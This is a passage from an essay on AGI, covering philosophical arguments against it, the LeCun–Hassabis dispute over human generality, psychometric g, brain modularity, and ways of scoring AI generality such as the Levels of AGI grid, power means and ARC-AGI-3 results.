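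Landgrebe and Smith also predict that machines will fail on text unlike anything in their training data. The AI-found proofs count directly against this prediction, since the proof of an open conjecture cannot have been in the training data. The proofs don't refute the whole argument, because mathematics has fixed rules and Landgrebe and Smith are mainly concerned with open-ended settings, such as conversation. A long record of machines working reliably in changing conditions would be better evidence against their argument.

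### Tacit knowledge and the body

From the 1960s onwards, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that computers lack the practical understanding that people get from living in the world. In *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized*, Fjelland (2020) revives the argument and concludes that AGI is impossible in principle. One part of it concerns tacit knowledge, meaning things people know how to do but cannot fully explain, such as riding a bicycle:

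1. General intelligence depends on tacit knowledge.
2. Nobody can put into a program what nobody can put into words.
3. Therefore, no program can have general intelligence.

The second premise was reasonable when programmers wrote every rule by hand, but it fails for programs that learn from examples. Nobody can list rules that tell cats from dogs in every photograph, but image networks learned to tell them apart without such a list. Language models have picked up tone and idiom in the same way.

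Fjelland knew about these methods and judged in 2020 that they had not brought AGI much closer. That judgement is out of date, because as of late 2026 a single general model can hold a conversation, write working software and help prove theorems. The new proofs are especially relevant because mathematicians often rely on hard-to-explain hunches about which approach will work.

The other part of the argument is that computers are not in the world, since they have no body, childhood or social life. Landgrebe and Smith add that much practical intelligence operates below consciousness, and that nobody could ever collect suitable training data for it. Written text contains little about how firmly to hold a wet glass, but cameras and touch sensors can record such actions, and a robot can gather more data by practising. People learn to drive largely by practice, yet driverless taxis already carry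 passengers through city traffic. Rapaport mentions Alan Turing's 1950 suggestion that a machine might have to learn as a child does, and proposes that such a machine could grow up in human society.

Unlike the other arguments here, this one doesn't count against brains, because a brain comes with a body. It rests on a real difference between people and a language model that only processes text. That difference is a reason to give machines sensors, bodies and experience, but it doesn't show that machines with all of these would still fall short. Proofs of conjectures have no bearing on this part of the argument, because proving a theorem doesn't require handling physical objects.

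### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argue that the mind is not a computer program, based on a theorem Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. The theorem concerns formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms and rules that a computer could follow. If such a system is consistent, meaning it never proves a contradiction, and covers enough arithmetic, there is a true sentence it cannot prove. Lucas and Penrose argue that a human mathematician can nevertheless see that the sentence is true. If so, no formal system, and therefore no computer program, captures everything the mathematician can do.

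The standard reply is that the mathematician knows only that the sentence is true *if the system is consistent*, and the system can usually prove that conditional statement itself. To know that the sentence is true, she must also know that the system is consistent, and she might have no way of knowing this if the system were a complete description of her own reasoning. *Paradigms for computation* quotes Penrose as concluding that mathematicians don't use a "knowably sound" procedure to find mathematical truth. They could still use a sound procedure without being able to know that it is sound, or one that sometimes gives wrong answers.

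*A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) applies similar limits to language models and accepts that they apply equally to human reasoning if it is also a finite formal system. Penrose avoids this conclusion by proposing that the brain does something no ordinary computer can do. An impossibility proof needs a difference of this kind between brains and computers, but Gödel's theorem doesn't show that it exists, and no experiment has established it.

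AI systems wrote some of their proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer checks every step, so the limits on formal systems did not stop a machine from proving those conjectures. The proofs don't refute Lucas and Penrose, who claimed only that every formal system misses some truths.

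## Are human beings generally intelligent?

People can learn a very wide range of skills, including many that did not exist when the human brain evolved. Like any learner, though, they cannot learn every possible skill. Whether this makes them "generally intelligent" depends partly on what the phrase means, which two of the best-known people in AI argued about publicly in December 2025.

### The argument between LeCun and Hassabis

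On a podcast that month, Yann LeCun said that there is "no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialised, so our feeling of being general is "simply an illusion". One of his examples was chess, where good play depends on searching many possible sequences of moves and people don't have enough memory to do much of that.

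LeCun had held this view for some time. Currin (2024), in *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence*, reports a lecture in which he said that the problems we can imagine are the ones we can imagine. People who judge the range of their intelligence by the problems that occur to them will never notice the problems they can't imagine.

Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to do well in every computable environment. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise somewhat in what it learns. But he called brains "extremely general" because a system of this type could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described both brains and large AI models as approximate Turing machines, meaning roughly universal computers.

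LeCun agreed that a trained person with an endless supply of pens and paper could carry out any computation, but replied that people are hopelessly inefficient at most of them. Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues make the same argument in a joint paper. They doubt that brains are even approximately Turing machines, and say that with finite time, memory and attention, people can handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems".

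Part of the disagreement is about vocabulary. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, LeCun says he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as people in every domain, but he objects to the word "general".

### What could a person learn with unlimited time?

Hassabis's argument blurs the difference between following a program and learning. Anyone who can read instructions can follow a program by hand, but very slowly. If a chess program takes a billion steps a second, a person who takes one step a second would need about 32 years to reproduce one second of its work. Given enough memory, a home computer from the 1980s could also run any program, but nobody would call it generally intelligent.

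Even with unlimited time, no learner that a computer could simulate can work out every computable pattern from examples. Another program could simulate the learner, find out whether it expects the next digit to be 0 or 1, and then produce the other digit. The resulting sequence is computable, but the learner gets every digit wrong. If brains are roughly Turing machines, as Hassabis says, there are computable patterns that no brain could work out from examples, although someone could explain the rule.

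LeCun's side of the argument has a similar weakness. Goldfeder and colleagues say that people can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible functions, and a small example confirms this. A grid of 10 by 10 squares, each black or white, can show 2^100 pictures, or about 1.3 × 10^30. A rule that labels each picture "yes" or "no" can give either answer for each one, so there are about 2^(1.3 × 10^30) rules. Suppose a brain has 10^14 connections and 32 bits are enough to describe each. Then there are at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) different brains, so almost none of the rules match anything a brain could do.

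However, by the same calculation, no computer that anyone could build is general in this sense either, so the calculation can't show that people are more specialised than anything else. Nearly all of these rules are also patternless lists of answers that nobody has reason to learn. It is more useful to ask how many worthwhile tasks people can learn in a reasonable time, which neither the Turing-machine argument nor the counting argument addresses.

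Hassabis gives better evidence when he points out that people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. LeCun himself gave another example in the lecture that Currin reports, when he said that any 17-year-old can learn to drive with 20 hours of practice. Driving does reuse some very old abilities, such as judging distance, and designing the 747 took many people with different skills. Even so, the evidence suggests that people can learn tasks well beyond those their brains evolved for.

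### Does losing at chess make people narrow?

Goldfeder and colleagues consider two reasons for calling people generally intelligent. The first is that an ordinary educated adult can do many different things, such as planning, moving around and thinking abstractly. They reply that the same adult can't play chess like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven. The second is that people can specialise in anything, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. They respond with the example of Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever. They argue that he represents the limit of human adaptation to chess, but is good at it only by human standards, because it isn't hard to write a program that plays far better.

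Losing to computers at chess shows that people are worse at one task, not that they can do fewer things. Suppose one system scores 60 out of 100 on each of a thousand tasks, and another scores 100 at chess and zero on everything else. The second system wins at chess, but the first is far more general. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes a similar comparison, in which humans are "paradigm examples of general intelligence" while a pocket calculator has none, although it is superhuman at arithmetic.

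The chess example does show that the best human performance can be far below what is possible. But no system could be close to the best possible at everything. If "general" required that, Carlsen's losses would prove that people aren't general, and the word would be useless for comparing people with machines.

Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers struggle with things people find easy, such as walking, and do well at some things people find hard, such as chess. They argue that evolution made people good at what they needed to survive, so walking feels easier to us than chess. This explanation is plausible, and it means that how hard a task feels to us is a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine.

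People can adapt to tasks they didn't specifically evolve to do. Writing is roughly 5,000 years old, too recent for evolution to have produced an ability specifically for reading, yet most children who are taught to read succeed. Goldfeder and colleagues say that people adapt very well "within the range of tasks that we evolved to address", but that range has to be very broad to include reading, algebra and computer programming. They also mention echolocation as something animals do and people can't do at a high level. Some blind people learn to find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes, although bats are much better at it.

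### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues think human intelligence is specialised, so they want the field to replace AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI), which is measured by how fast a system learns new tasks. They accept that human performance might be a useful early reference point, but a program that learns a game by playing against itself can surpass people without imitating them.

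Goldfeder and colleagues suggest two methods. The first is self-supervised learning, in which a system learns by predicting one part of its data from the rest, so nobody has to label the data. The second is a world model, which predicts the results of an action and so lets a system plan for situations it hasn't met. A robot with a good world model could work out, without trying it, that pulling a tablecloth will bring down the glasses. Goldfeder and colleagues favour models that predict the important features of a scene over those that predict every pixel, but they don't insist on any one design.

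SAI is a more demanding goal than its proponents' criticism of generality suggests. The system must become better than people at everything they can do, and must also learn to do things they can't. But the definition doesn't say whether it must keep its old skills as it learns new ones. A system that forgot how to translate when it learned to drive might qualify, though it would be much less useful than one that could do both.

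People can learn new skills impressively fast. A teenager, for example, can learn to drive in 20 hours. Goldfeder and colleagues' own standard is speed of learning, so it gives a reason to think of people as broadly adaptable.

### What psychologists mean by general intelligence

Psychologists have used "general intelligence" in another sense for more than a century. They start from differences between people and ask whether those who do well on one kind of test also do well on others.

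A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores go together. It is 1 if they rise together in a perfect straight line, 0 if there is no straight-line trend, and −1 if one falls in a perfect straight line as the other rises. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that scores on different mental tests all correlate positively. For example, people with above-average vocabularies tend to be above average at mental arithmetic. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* describes this pattern, called the positive manifold, as one of the most replicated findings in psychology.

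The g factor summarises the pattern in a single number for each person. Krakauer (2026) explains in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that one common way to calculate it uses the first principal component. Researchers rescale every test to have the same average and spread, then find the weighted sum of scores that varies most from person to person. This sum captures most of the variation in scores when the tests overlap heavily, and much less when they have little in common.

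When every pair of tests has the same positive correlation r, the share of the total variance that this sum captures is

(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

where k is the number of tests. For ten tests with correlations of 0.4, the share is (1 + 9 × 0.4) / 10, or 46%. With no correlation it would be 10%, which is what any single test contributes. In real tests of people, both Krakauer and Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, put the usual share at 40–60%. The rest reflects narrower abilities, such as spatial skill, along with errors of measurement.

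The g factor helps to predict school results and job performance. Krakauer cites research in which g scores from separately designed sets of tests correlated above 0.95. A person's g score therefore doesn't depend much on which broad set of tests a researcher chooses.

However, g does not measure how many kinds of task people can do. If everyone had the same abilities, there would be no differences to correlate, and g would disappear without anyone losing a skill. Krakauer also cites evidence of a g factor in mice, whose range of abilities is much narrower than ours. The positive manifold therefore can't show whether LeCun or Hassabis is right about human generality.

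### Why g need not be a single ability

Spearman thought g reflected a kind of mental energy that people have in different amounts. Others have proposed processing speed or working memory, the ability to keep information in mind while using it. On all these views, g causes people to do well or badly on tests, much as the temperature of a room causes the readings on several thermometers. In *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) contrast this with an economic index, which summarises how companies are doing but doesn't cause their success.

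In 1916, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed how g could work like an index. He suggested that each test draws on a sample of many small mental processes, which he called bonds, and that scores correlate because the samples overlap. To illustrate, suppose each person rolls three dice, A, B and C, to set the strength of three unrelated processes. Test 1 adds A and B, test 2 adds B and C, and test 3 adds A and C. Each test shares one of its two dice with each of the others, so every correlation is 0.5. By the formula above, the first principal component accounts for two-thirds of the variance, although no die affects all three tests.

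The same idea can produce realistic figures. If there are 100 equally important processes and each test uses 40 of them at random, two tests will share 16 on average. Their correlation will be about 0.4 (16 ÷ 40), so a g factor will account for about 46% of the variance in ten such tests. The chance that at least one process is used in all ten is only about 1%.

Thomson never said what the bonds were, which makes his theory hard to test. The simple version also doesn't explain why correlations are stronger within groups of tests, such as verbal or spatial tests. The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck objected that some very narrow tests are closely related to g even though they should draw on few bonds. Van der Maas and colleagues, who report this objection, say the evidence for it may not be robust.

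Process overlap theory, which Kovacs and Conway proposed in 2016, gives the processes a psychological meaning. Some are specific to verbal or spatial tasks. Others control attention, for example by keeping a goal in mind or ignoring a distraction, and many tests need them. Conway and colleagues stress that no single process is necessary for every test. In their model, strength in one kind of process can't make up for weakness in another. If someone has a 90% chance of handling the spatial part of a puzzle and a 40% chance of handling the attention part, the chance of solving it is 0.9 × 0.4, or 36%. Even perfect spatial skill would raise this only to 40%. Because many tests need control of attention, weakness in it would lower scores on many different tests.

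Mutualism explains g through development. Van der Maas and colleagues describe a model in which abilities start out unrelated but help each other grow, as when a larger vocabulary makes it easier to reason and better reasoning makes it easier to learn words. Each ability xᵢ changes according to

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ

where the sum covers all the other abilities.

- aᵢ is the speed at which the ability grows.
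- Kᵢ is the level it would reach without help, which depends on the person's genes and environment.
- Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i.

If two abilities help each other at a strength of 0.2, they stop growing when x₁ = K₁ + 0.2x₂ and x₂ = K₂ + 0.2x₁. Suppose that, without this help, two children would both reach level 10 in reasoning, but one would reach level 5 in vocabulary and the other level 15. The equations give them final reasoning levels of about 11.5 and 13.5, so the child with more potential in vocabulary also ends up better at reasoning. If the unaided levels are uncorrelated and vary equally across a population, the final levels will have a correlation of about 0.38.

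One objection to mutualism is that it implies the correlations should be weaker in small children and strengthen with age, yet g seems stable from about age three. Van der Maas and a colleague have replied that this misunderstands what the model predicts.

Test scores alone may be unable to settle the matter. Van der Maas and colleagues note that a simple mutualism model and a simple model with one underlying ability predict exactly the same correlations. They think that a general ability, overlapping processes and processes that strengthen one another could all contribute. The g factor is therefore consistent with a single general ability but isn't good evidence for one. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) defines general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many environments, and denies that it is a unified capacity. People could be generally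 intelligent in that sense whichever theory of g is correct.

### Is the mind a set of modules?

Another way to look for a general ability is to ask how a single mind is organised. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that perception and language depend on modules, which are fast, automatic systems that each handle one kind of information and do not use most of what the person knows. For example, two equal lines can seem to have different lengths because of the arrowheads at their ends, even after you have measured them. Fodor did not think the whole mind works like this, because almost anything people know might be relevant when they decide what to believe. A juror, for instance, might doubt a witness because of something she once learned about street lighting.

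The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby went further, comparing the mind to a Swiss army knife with many tools that evolved for particular problems, such as choosing a mate or spotting cheats. Some of their evidence comes from a puzzle with four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and people must choose which cards to turn over to check the rule "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". The answer is A and 7, but usually fewer than a quarter of people get it right. Most people succeed at a version where the rule is that beer drinkers must be adults, and they must choose whom to check from a beer drinker, a cola drinker, an adult and a child.

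Cosmides and Tooby concluded that people have a specialised ability to detect those who take a benefit without meeting its conditions. Fodor objected that the two puzzles differ in their logic as well as their subject. In the abstract puzzle, people have to find out whether a rule is true, while in the other they accept the rule and look for anyone breaking it. The experiment also can't show that the mind has only specialised abilities, because some people solve the abstract version.

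The computer scientist Marvin Minsky took the idea of separate parts furthest in *The Society of Mind* (1986), where he described the mind as a large collection of simple "agents", none of them intelligent. In his example of a child stacking blocks, an agent named Builder only switches on other agents, which start the tower, add blocks and decide when to stop. The agent that adds blocks depends on others that find, grasp and place them. Builder resembles a coordinator of specialists, except that Minsky's coordinators are as simple as the parts they control. The book proposes how a mind could work, but offers little experimental evidence that human minds work that way.

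### Does the brain have a coordinator?

Brain research supports part of the modular view. Some areas respond much more strongly to faces than to other objects, and damage to them can leave a person unable to recognise friends by sight. Other areas respond to language but hardly at all to arithmetic. Some people who have lost nearly all their language after a stroke can still do sums or play chess.

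Other brain regions take part in many kinds of difficult task. The neuroscientist John Duncan named them the multiple-demand network. They lie in the frontal and parietal lobes, towards the front and upper back of the brain. In 2013, Evelina Fedorenko, Duncan and Nancy Kanwisher scanned people doing easy and hard versions of several tasks, including arithmetic, remembering locations and ignoring misleading information. They analysed each person's brain separately, because averaging across people can make neighbouring regions seem to overlap. They found that the same regions were more active during the harder versions of very different tasks.

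Studies of brain injuries are better evidence that a region is necessary than scans are, because a region can be active without being necessary. Duncan and his colleagues found that damage to this network predicted a loss of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, better than damage elsewhere did. This fits process overlap theory, which traces much of g to processes that control attention, but only loosely, since Conway and colleagues say that the original theory treated the brain's executive system as a "black box".

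Duncan suggests that the network divides a complex task into steps and directs attention to what matters at each step, which is similar to what a coordinator does in an AI system. But the network also seems to do some of the work itself. In monkeys, many cells in the frontal lobes change what they respond to when the task changes, so the same cells help with different problems. Specialised areas also communicate directly with one another, and people do many familiar things, such as chatting or walking, without relying much on the network. The brain therefore has both specialised and general-purpose parts, but it doesn't appear to have a coordinator that assigns every task.

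Some parts of the brain become specialised only through learning. People who learn to read develop a small area that responds strongly to written words, in roughly the same place in most brains. It can't have evolved for reading, so practice must have adapted tissue that originally did something else. A flexible learner can therefore develop specialised parts, so finding them in an adult brain is not evidence against a general ability to learn.

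Goldfeder and colleagues describe the brain as "a system of systems" and infer that no single system will be able to adapt as people do. The description is reasonable, but the inference doesn't follow, because a brain is also a single system whose parts develop together and learn from the same experiences. The brain shows that a mixture of specialised and general-purpose parts can produce human abilities, but not that an artificial system would need the same arrangement.

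## How can generality be measured by degrees?

People can do a wide range of things without being good at everything, so comparing machines with them requires a scale rather than a yes/no test. The scale's designers must decide which tasks count and whether strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. Existing scales differ on both points.

### Levels of depth and breadth

Morris and colleagues' "Levels of AGI" grid classifies AI systems by the breadth and depth of their abilities. A system is "emerging" if it performs about as well as an unskilled person, "competent" if it reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "expert" at the 90th, "virtuoso" at the 99th, and "superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. A narrow system has to reach a level in only one area, but a general system must reach it across most tasks. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) note in *Characterizing AI Agents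 for Alignment and Governance* that the scheme rated general systems of around 2024 no higher than "emerging".

A system's rating depends heavily on what "most" means. Suppose a system reaches the 99th percentile on 60% of tasks and the 20th on the rest. It rates as a virtuoso if "most" means more than half, but falls below competent if "most" means nine tasks in ten.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, credits the grid with making breadth an explicit question. It also notes that there is no agreed procedure for changing the levels or choosing the tests. Those decisions remain tied to Google DeepMind, which builds some of the models the grid rates.

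The grid has only two columns for breadth, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel find that too coarse and propose five grades, from a system that handles one specialised task up to full generality. The grid puts a chess program and a driverless car in the same column, although driving involves recognising objects, predicting what other people will do and planning a route. Five grades describe the difference better, but somebody still has to decide where one field ends and the next begins, such as whether law counts as one field or twenty.

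### Ten abilities and one score

Hendrycks and colleagues start from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which sorts human mental abilities into broad groups and underlies most modern intelligence tests. They score AI systems on ten abilities, each worth up to 10 percentage points, so an AGI would score 100%.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
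| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The scores for each ability are more informative than the totals. GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 in seven abilities, but not at all in speed or in either kind of long-term memory. In August 2026, the project page by Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores for only these two models, so GPT-5's total of 57% is a poor guide to the much stronger models of late 2026.

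Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth. Other weights would also be reasonable. If storing memories counted for 30% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5's score would drop from 57% to 44%. The list of abilities is also a choice, and theirs leaves out manual dexterity, which plumbers and surgeons need. Burnell and colleagues argue that existing measures don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with human performance.

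### What an average hides

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to calculating the score by adding up points for separate abilities. A system that scores 90% on speed gets 9 points, even if it can't store any new memories. He doubts that such a system is generally intelligent, however well it scores on other abilities.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes replacing the ordinary average with a family of averages that penalise weak areas. For n abilities with scores s₁ to sₙ, the formula is

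AGIₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

The number p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. At p = 1, the result is the ordinary (arithmetic) mean. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, which multiplies the n scores together and takes the nth root. At p = −1, it is the harmonic mean, which penalises low scores more heavily. As p falls further, the result approaches the lowest score.

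Here are the results for three imaginary systems, each with three abilities:

| Type of average | 60, 60, 60 | 90, 90, 0 | 90, 90, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (p = 1) | 60 | 60 | 60.3 |
| p = 0.5 | 60 | 40 | 44.3 |
| Geometric (p = 0) | 60 | 0 | 20.1 |
| Harmonic (p = −1) | 60 | 0 | 2.9 |
| Lowest score | 60 | 0 | 1 |

The first two systems have the same arithmetic mean but different geometric means. However, the geometric mean also differs greatly between the last two systems, which are only one point apart in one ability.

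Fourati's overall measure is the average of AGIₚ over all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-4 scores 7% on this measure and GPT-5 scores 24%. He also imagines a successor to GPT-5 that is identical except that it scores 30% instead of zero for storing memories. Its arithmetic mean would be 60%, only 3 points higher than GPT-5's, but its geometric mean would be about 54%, compared with zero for GPT-5.

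However, Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, even though a zero in any ability should make the mean zero. He gets a positive result because he replaces zeros with a tiny positive number to keep the formula working. If he had replaced them with 1%, GPT-5 would have scored about 39%, so the result depends heavily on a number chosen for technical convenience. He supports his measure by noting that 24% is close to the 18% that a version of GPT-5 scored on a puzzle test called ARC-AGI-2. This is weak support because the two percentages have no common unit.

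It is also debatable whether a single zero should reduce the total score to zero. A person blind from birth would score zero for visual processing, so the geometric mean would rate her intelligence at zero, which is absurd. The arithmetic mean could still give her up to 90%.

The right average depends on how tasks combine abilities. Suppose the scores 90, 90 and 0 are percentage success rates. If each task needs only one of the three abilities, and each ability is needed equally often, the system will succeed at 60% of its tasks. If every task needs all three, it will succeed at none. Real work includes both single-ability tasks and tasks that need all three, so no single value of p is correct for every purpose.

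Averages can also hide which tasks a system fails. One model might fail only the hardest fifth of its tasks and another only the easiest fifth, yet both would score 80%. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, recommend plotting success against difficulty. They measure generality as 1 divided by the spread of a model's successes along the difficulty scale, so a model scores well if it succeeds at nearly all tasks up to some difficulty and very few beyond it.

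The plot is useful, but the generality formula can mislead. A system that solves everything up to difficulty 1, and nothing harder, scores about 32 times higher than a system that solves everything up to difficulty 10. Yet the first system is not more general in the ordinary sense. The score makes sense only alongside a measure of how much the system can do.

### Measuring how fast a system learns

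All of these scores measure skill. Chollet objects, in Krakauer's summary, that a company can produce skill with enough training data. Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure how efficiently a system learns instead. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs them, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

The first two versions of the test consist of puzzles with coloured grids. The test taker has to work out a hidden rule from a few examples and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses small games instead. According to Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a set of permitted actions, but is not told the rules or the goal. The player has to experiment to find out what the objects are, what the actions do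 and what counts as winning.

The score depends on how many actions the AI needs compared with people. According to The Decoder, the formula at launch for each level was (human actions ÷ AI actions)², with a maximum of 1. If a person needs 10 actions and the AI needs 100, the AI scores 1%. Only actions that change the game count, so thinking doesn't lower the score.

The human baseline was originally the second-best of ten first-time players. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this was too strict, because in at least one level an unlucky early choice could rule out the best possible result. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* uses the median number of actions among players who completed the level. The players came from a group of about 500 members of the public who were not selected for skill at puzzles. People can solve all the games, but the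 median leaves out anyone who tried a level and failed.

When the test came out, the best AI models scored below 1%. The table shows later results, taken from Zeng and colleagues, ARC Prize's *Results* and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard setup | With the provider's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
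| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) compares two setups for testing a model. In the standard setup, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes for itself. The other setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The paper describes one game in which no leading model had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with these features on.

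ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should manage with the standard setup, which treats every company's model alike. But people remember their earlier moves, so the setup with memory is arguably the fairer comparison. With memory, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this way.

These results are strong evidence that current models can work out unfamiliar rules for themselves, but weaker evidence of generality, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, and their designers deliberately left out language and knowledge of the world. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, expects many failures on open-ended real-world tasks, and ARC Prize itself doesn't claim that the model is an AGI.

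The score also leaves out much of what Chollet's definition includes. It doesn't count computation, and GPT-6 Astra's best run cost almost $19,000. It doesn't adjust for practice before the test either, so a model trained on thousands of similar games would appear to learn the new ones quickly.

High scores don't always need expensive hardware, though. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system based on a freely available model that scored 75.6% on ARC-AGI-3 in nine hours, on a single graphics card without internet access.

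A system can also score well on ARC-AGI without having broad abilities. Faisal reports that a very small model, trained from scratch, scored 35.7% on ARC-AGI-2. That is about twice the 2025 score of GPT-5 Pro, a much larger model that can also write essays and computer programs. ARC-AGI tests the ability to learn from little experience, which is one important ingredient of generality, but it has to be combined with another measure to show how many kinds of task a system can learn.

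ARC Prize is working on ARC-AGI-4, which will test whether systems can invent new ideas and should appear in early 2027. The foundation aims to measure the remaining gap between AI and people, so it replaces each test once models can pass it. A score of 100% therefore means that a system has closed the gap that one version measured.

### Equal steps need not be equal gains

GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4 on the ten-ability test. Another 30 points would not necessarily be an equally large improvement, because a point may represent a larger gain on some parts of the scale than on others. On the Celsius scale, by contrast, a rise from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase in temperature as a rise from 20 to 30.

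The ARC-AGI-3 formula shows how a scoring rule can create uneven steps. It squares the ratio of human actions to AI actions. If people need 10 actions for a level, an AI that also needs 10 scores 100%, one that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 40 scores 6.25%. The first doubling of actions lowers the score by 75 points, and the second lowers it by 18.75. Without the square, the scores would be 100%, 50% and 25%, so the three systems would stay in the same order but the gaps between them would change.

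*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that this problem affects every current measure of AI capability. One popular index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen in a fairly straight line, while the length of the tasks that models can complete has risen exponentially. According to the essay, the two graphs show essentially the same progress on differently stretched scales. If task length were directly proportional to capability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 would have been bigger than all previous progress in AI combined, which is hard to believe.

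This criticism applies less to rankings. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but not 50% better. Similarly, GPT-5 is clearly more general than GPT-4, but that doesn't mean GPT-5 is 57% of the way to AGI, or that the remaining 43 points will take as much work as 43 earlier ones.

### Can a threshold still matter?

Even if generality is a matter of degree, a line between AGI and everything below it may not be arbitrary, because a small change in degree can have a large practical effect. Suppose a job has ten steps and a system must complete them all without help. If it succeeds at each step 90% of the time, and failures are independent, it finishes the job about 35% of the time. At 99% per step, it finishes about 90% of the time. Somewhere between those two completion rates, it becomes sensible to let the system work alone.

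Shane Legg has proposed a threshold called "minimal AGI", which an artificial agent reaches when it can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. "Full AGI" would cover everything human minds can do, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies. Artificial superintelligence lies beyond that. Frontier Voices' profile *Shane Legg* reports that he doesn't see AGI as a yes/no matter. He places the minimal level at the point where an AI no longer fails at cognitive tasks in ways that would surprise us in a person.

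Minimal AGI therefore depends on a system's weakest abilities, so an average score cannot show that a system has reached it. GPT-5 would have missed minimal AGI because of its memory, however good its mathematics was. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) sets out a scheme with the same structure, in which a system reaches a level only if its worst result in each family of abilities, such as reasoning, memory and social interaction, meets a minimum.

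An uneven system can do some of what Legg assigns to full AGI before it reaches minimal AGI. Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, is an exceptional achievement of that kind. A model can contribute to such a proof and still make mistakes in everyday tasks that would be surprising in an office worker. Major discoveries by AI could therefore come before minimal AGI, which makes it a poor signal of when to expect them.

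The threshold is also stricter than it sounds. If 90% of adults could do each of 100 tasks, and the abilities were unrelated, only about one adult in 38,000 could do all 100. Real abilities are positively correlated, so more people would succeed, but many ordinary adults would still fail at least one task. Requiring a machine to pass every task would therefore hold it to a higher standard than the people it was supposed to match. A fairer rule would allow it about as many failures as a typical person has, as long as none was too serious.

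Under such a rule, an employer could give a minimal AGI almost any ordinary desk job without first checking whether the job depended on one of the system's blind spots. An employer couldn't assume this of a system that scored 57%, or even 90% if the missing points were all in one ability. The threshold would still depend on which tasks were chosen and how many failures were allowed, so reasonable examiners could disagree about a system close to it. There would be little reason to doubt that GPT-5 falls below it, since it scored zero for storing anything it had just learned.

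## Do AI models have one general ability or many separate ones?

AI models that do well on one benchmark (a standard set of test questions) usually do well on others. One number per model therefore predicts most of its scores, as the g factor does for people. The same pattern would appear if companies improved many separate abilities at once, so it doesn't prove that models have a single general ability. A better test is to train a model in one subject and see whether it improves in others, but the results so far are mixed.

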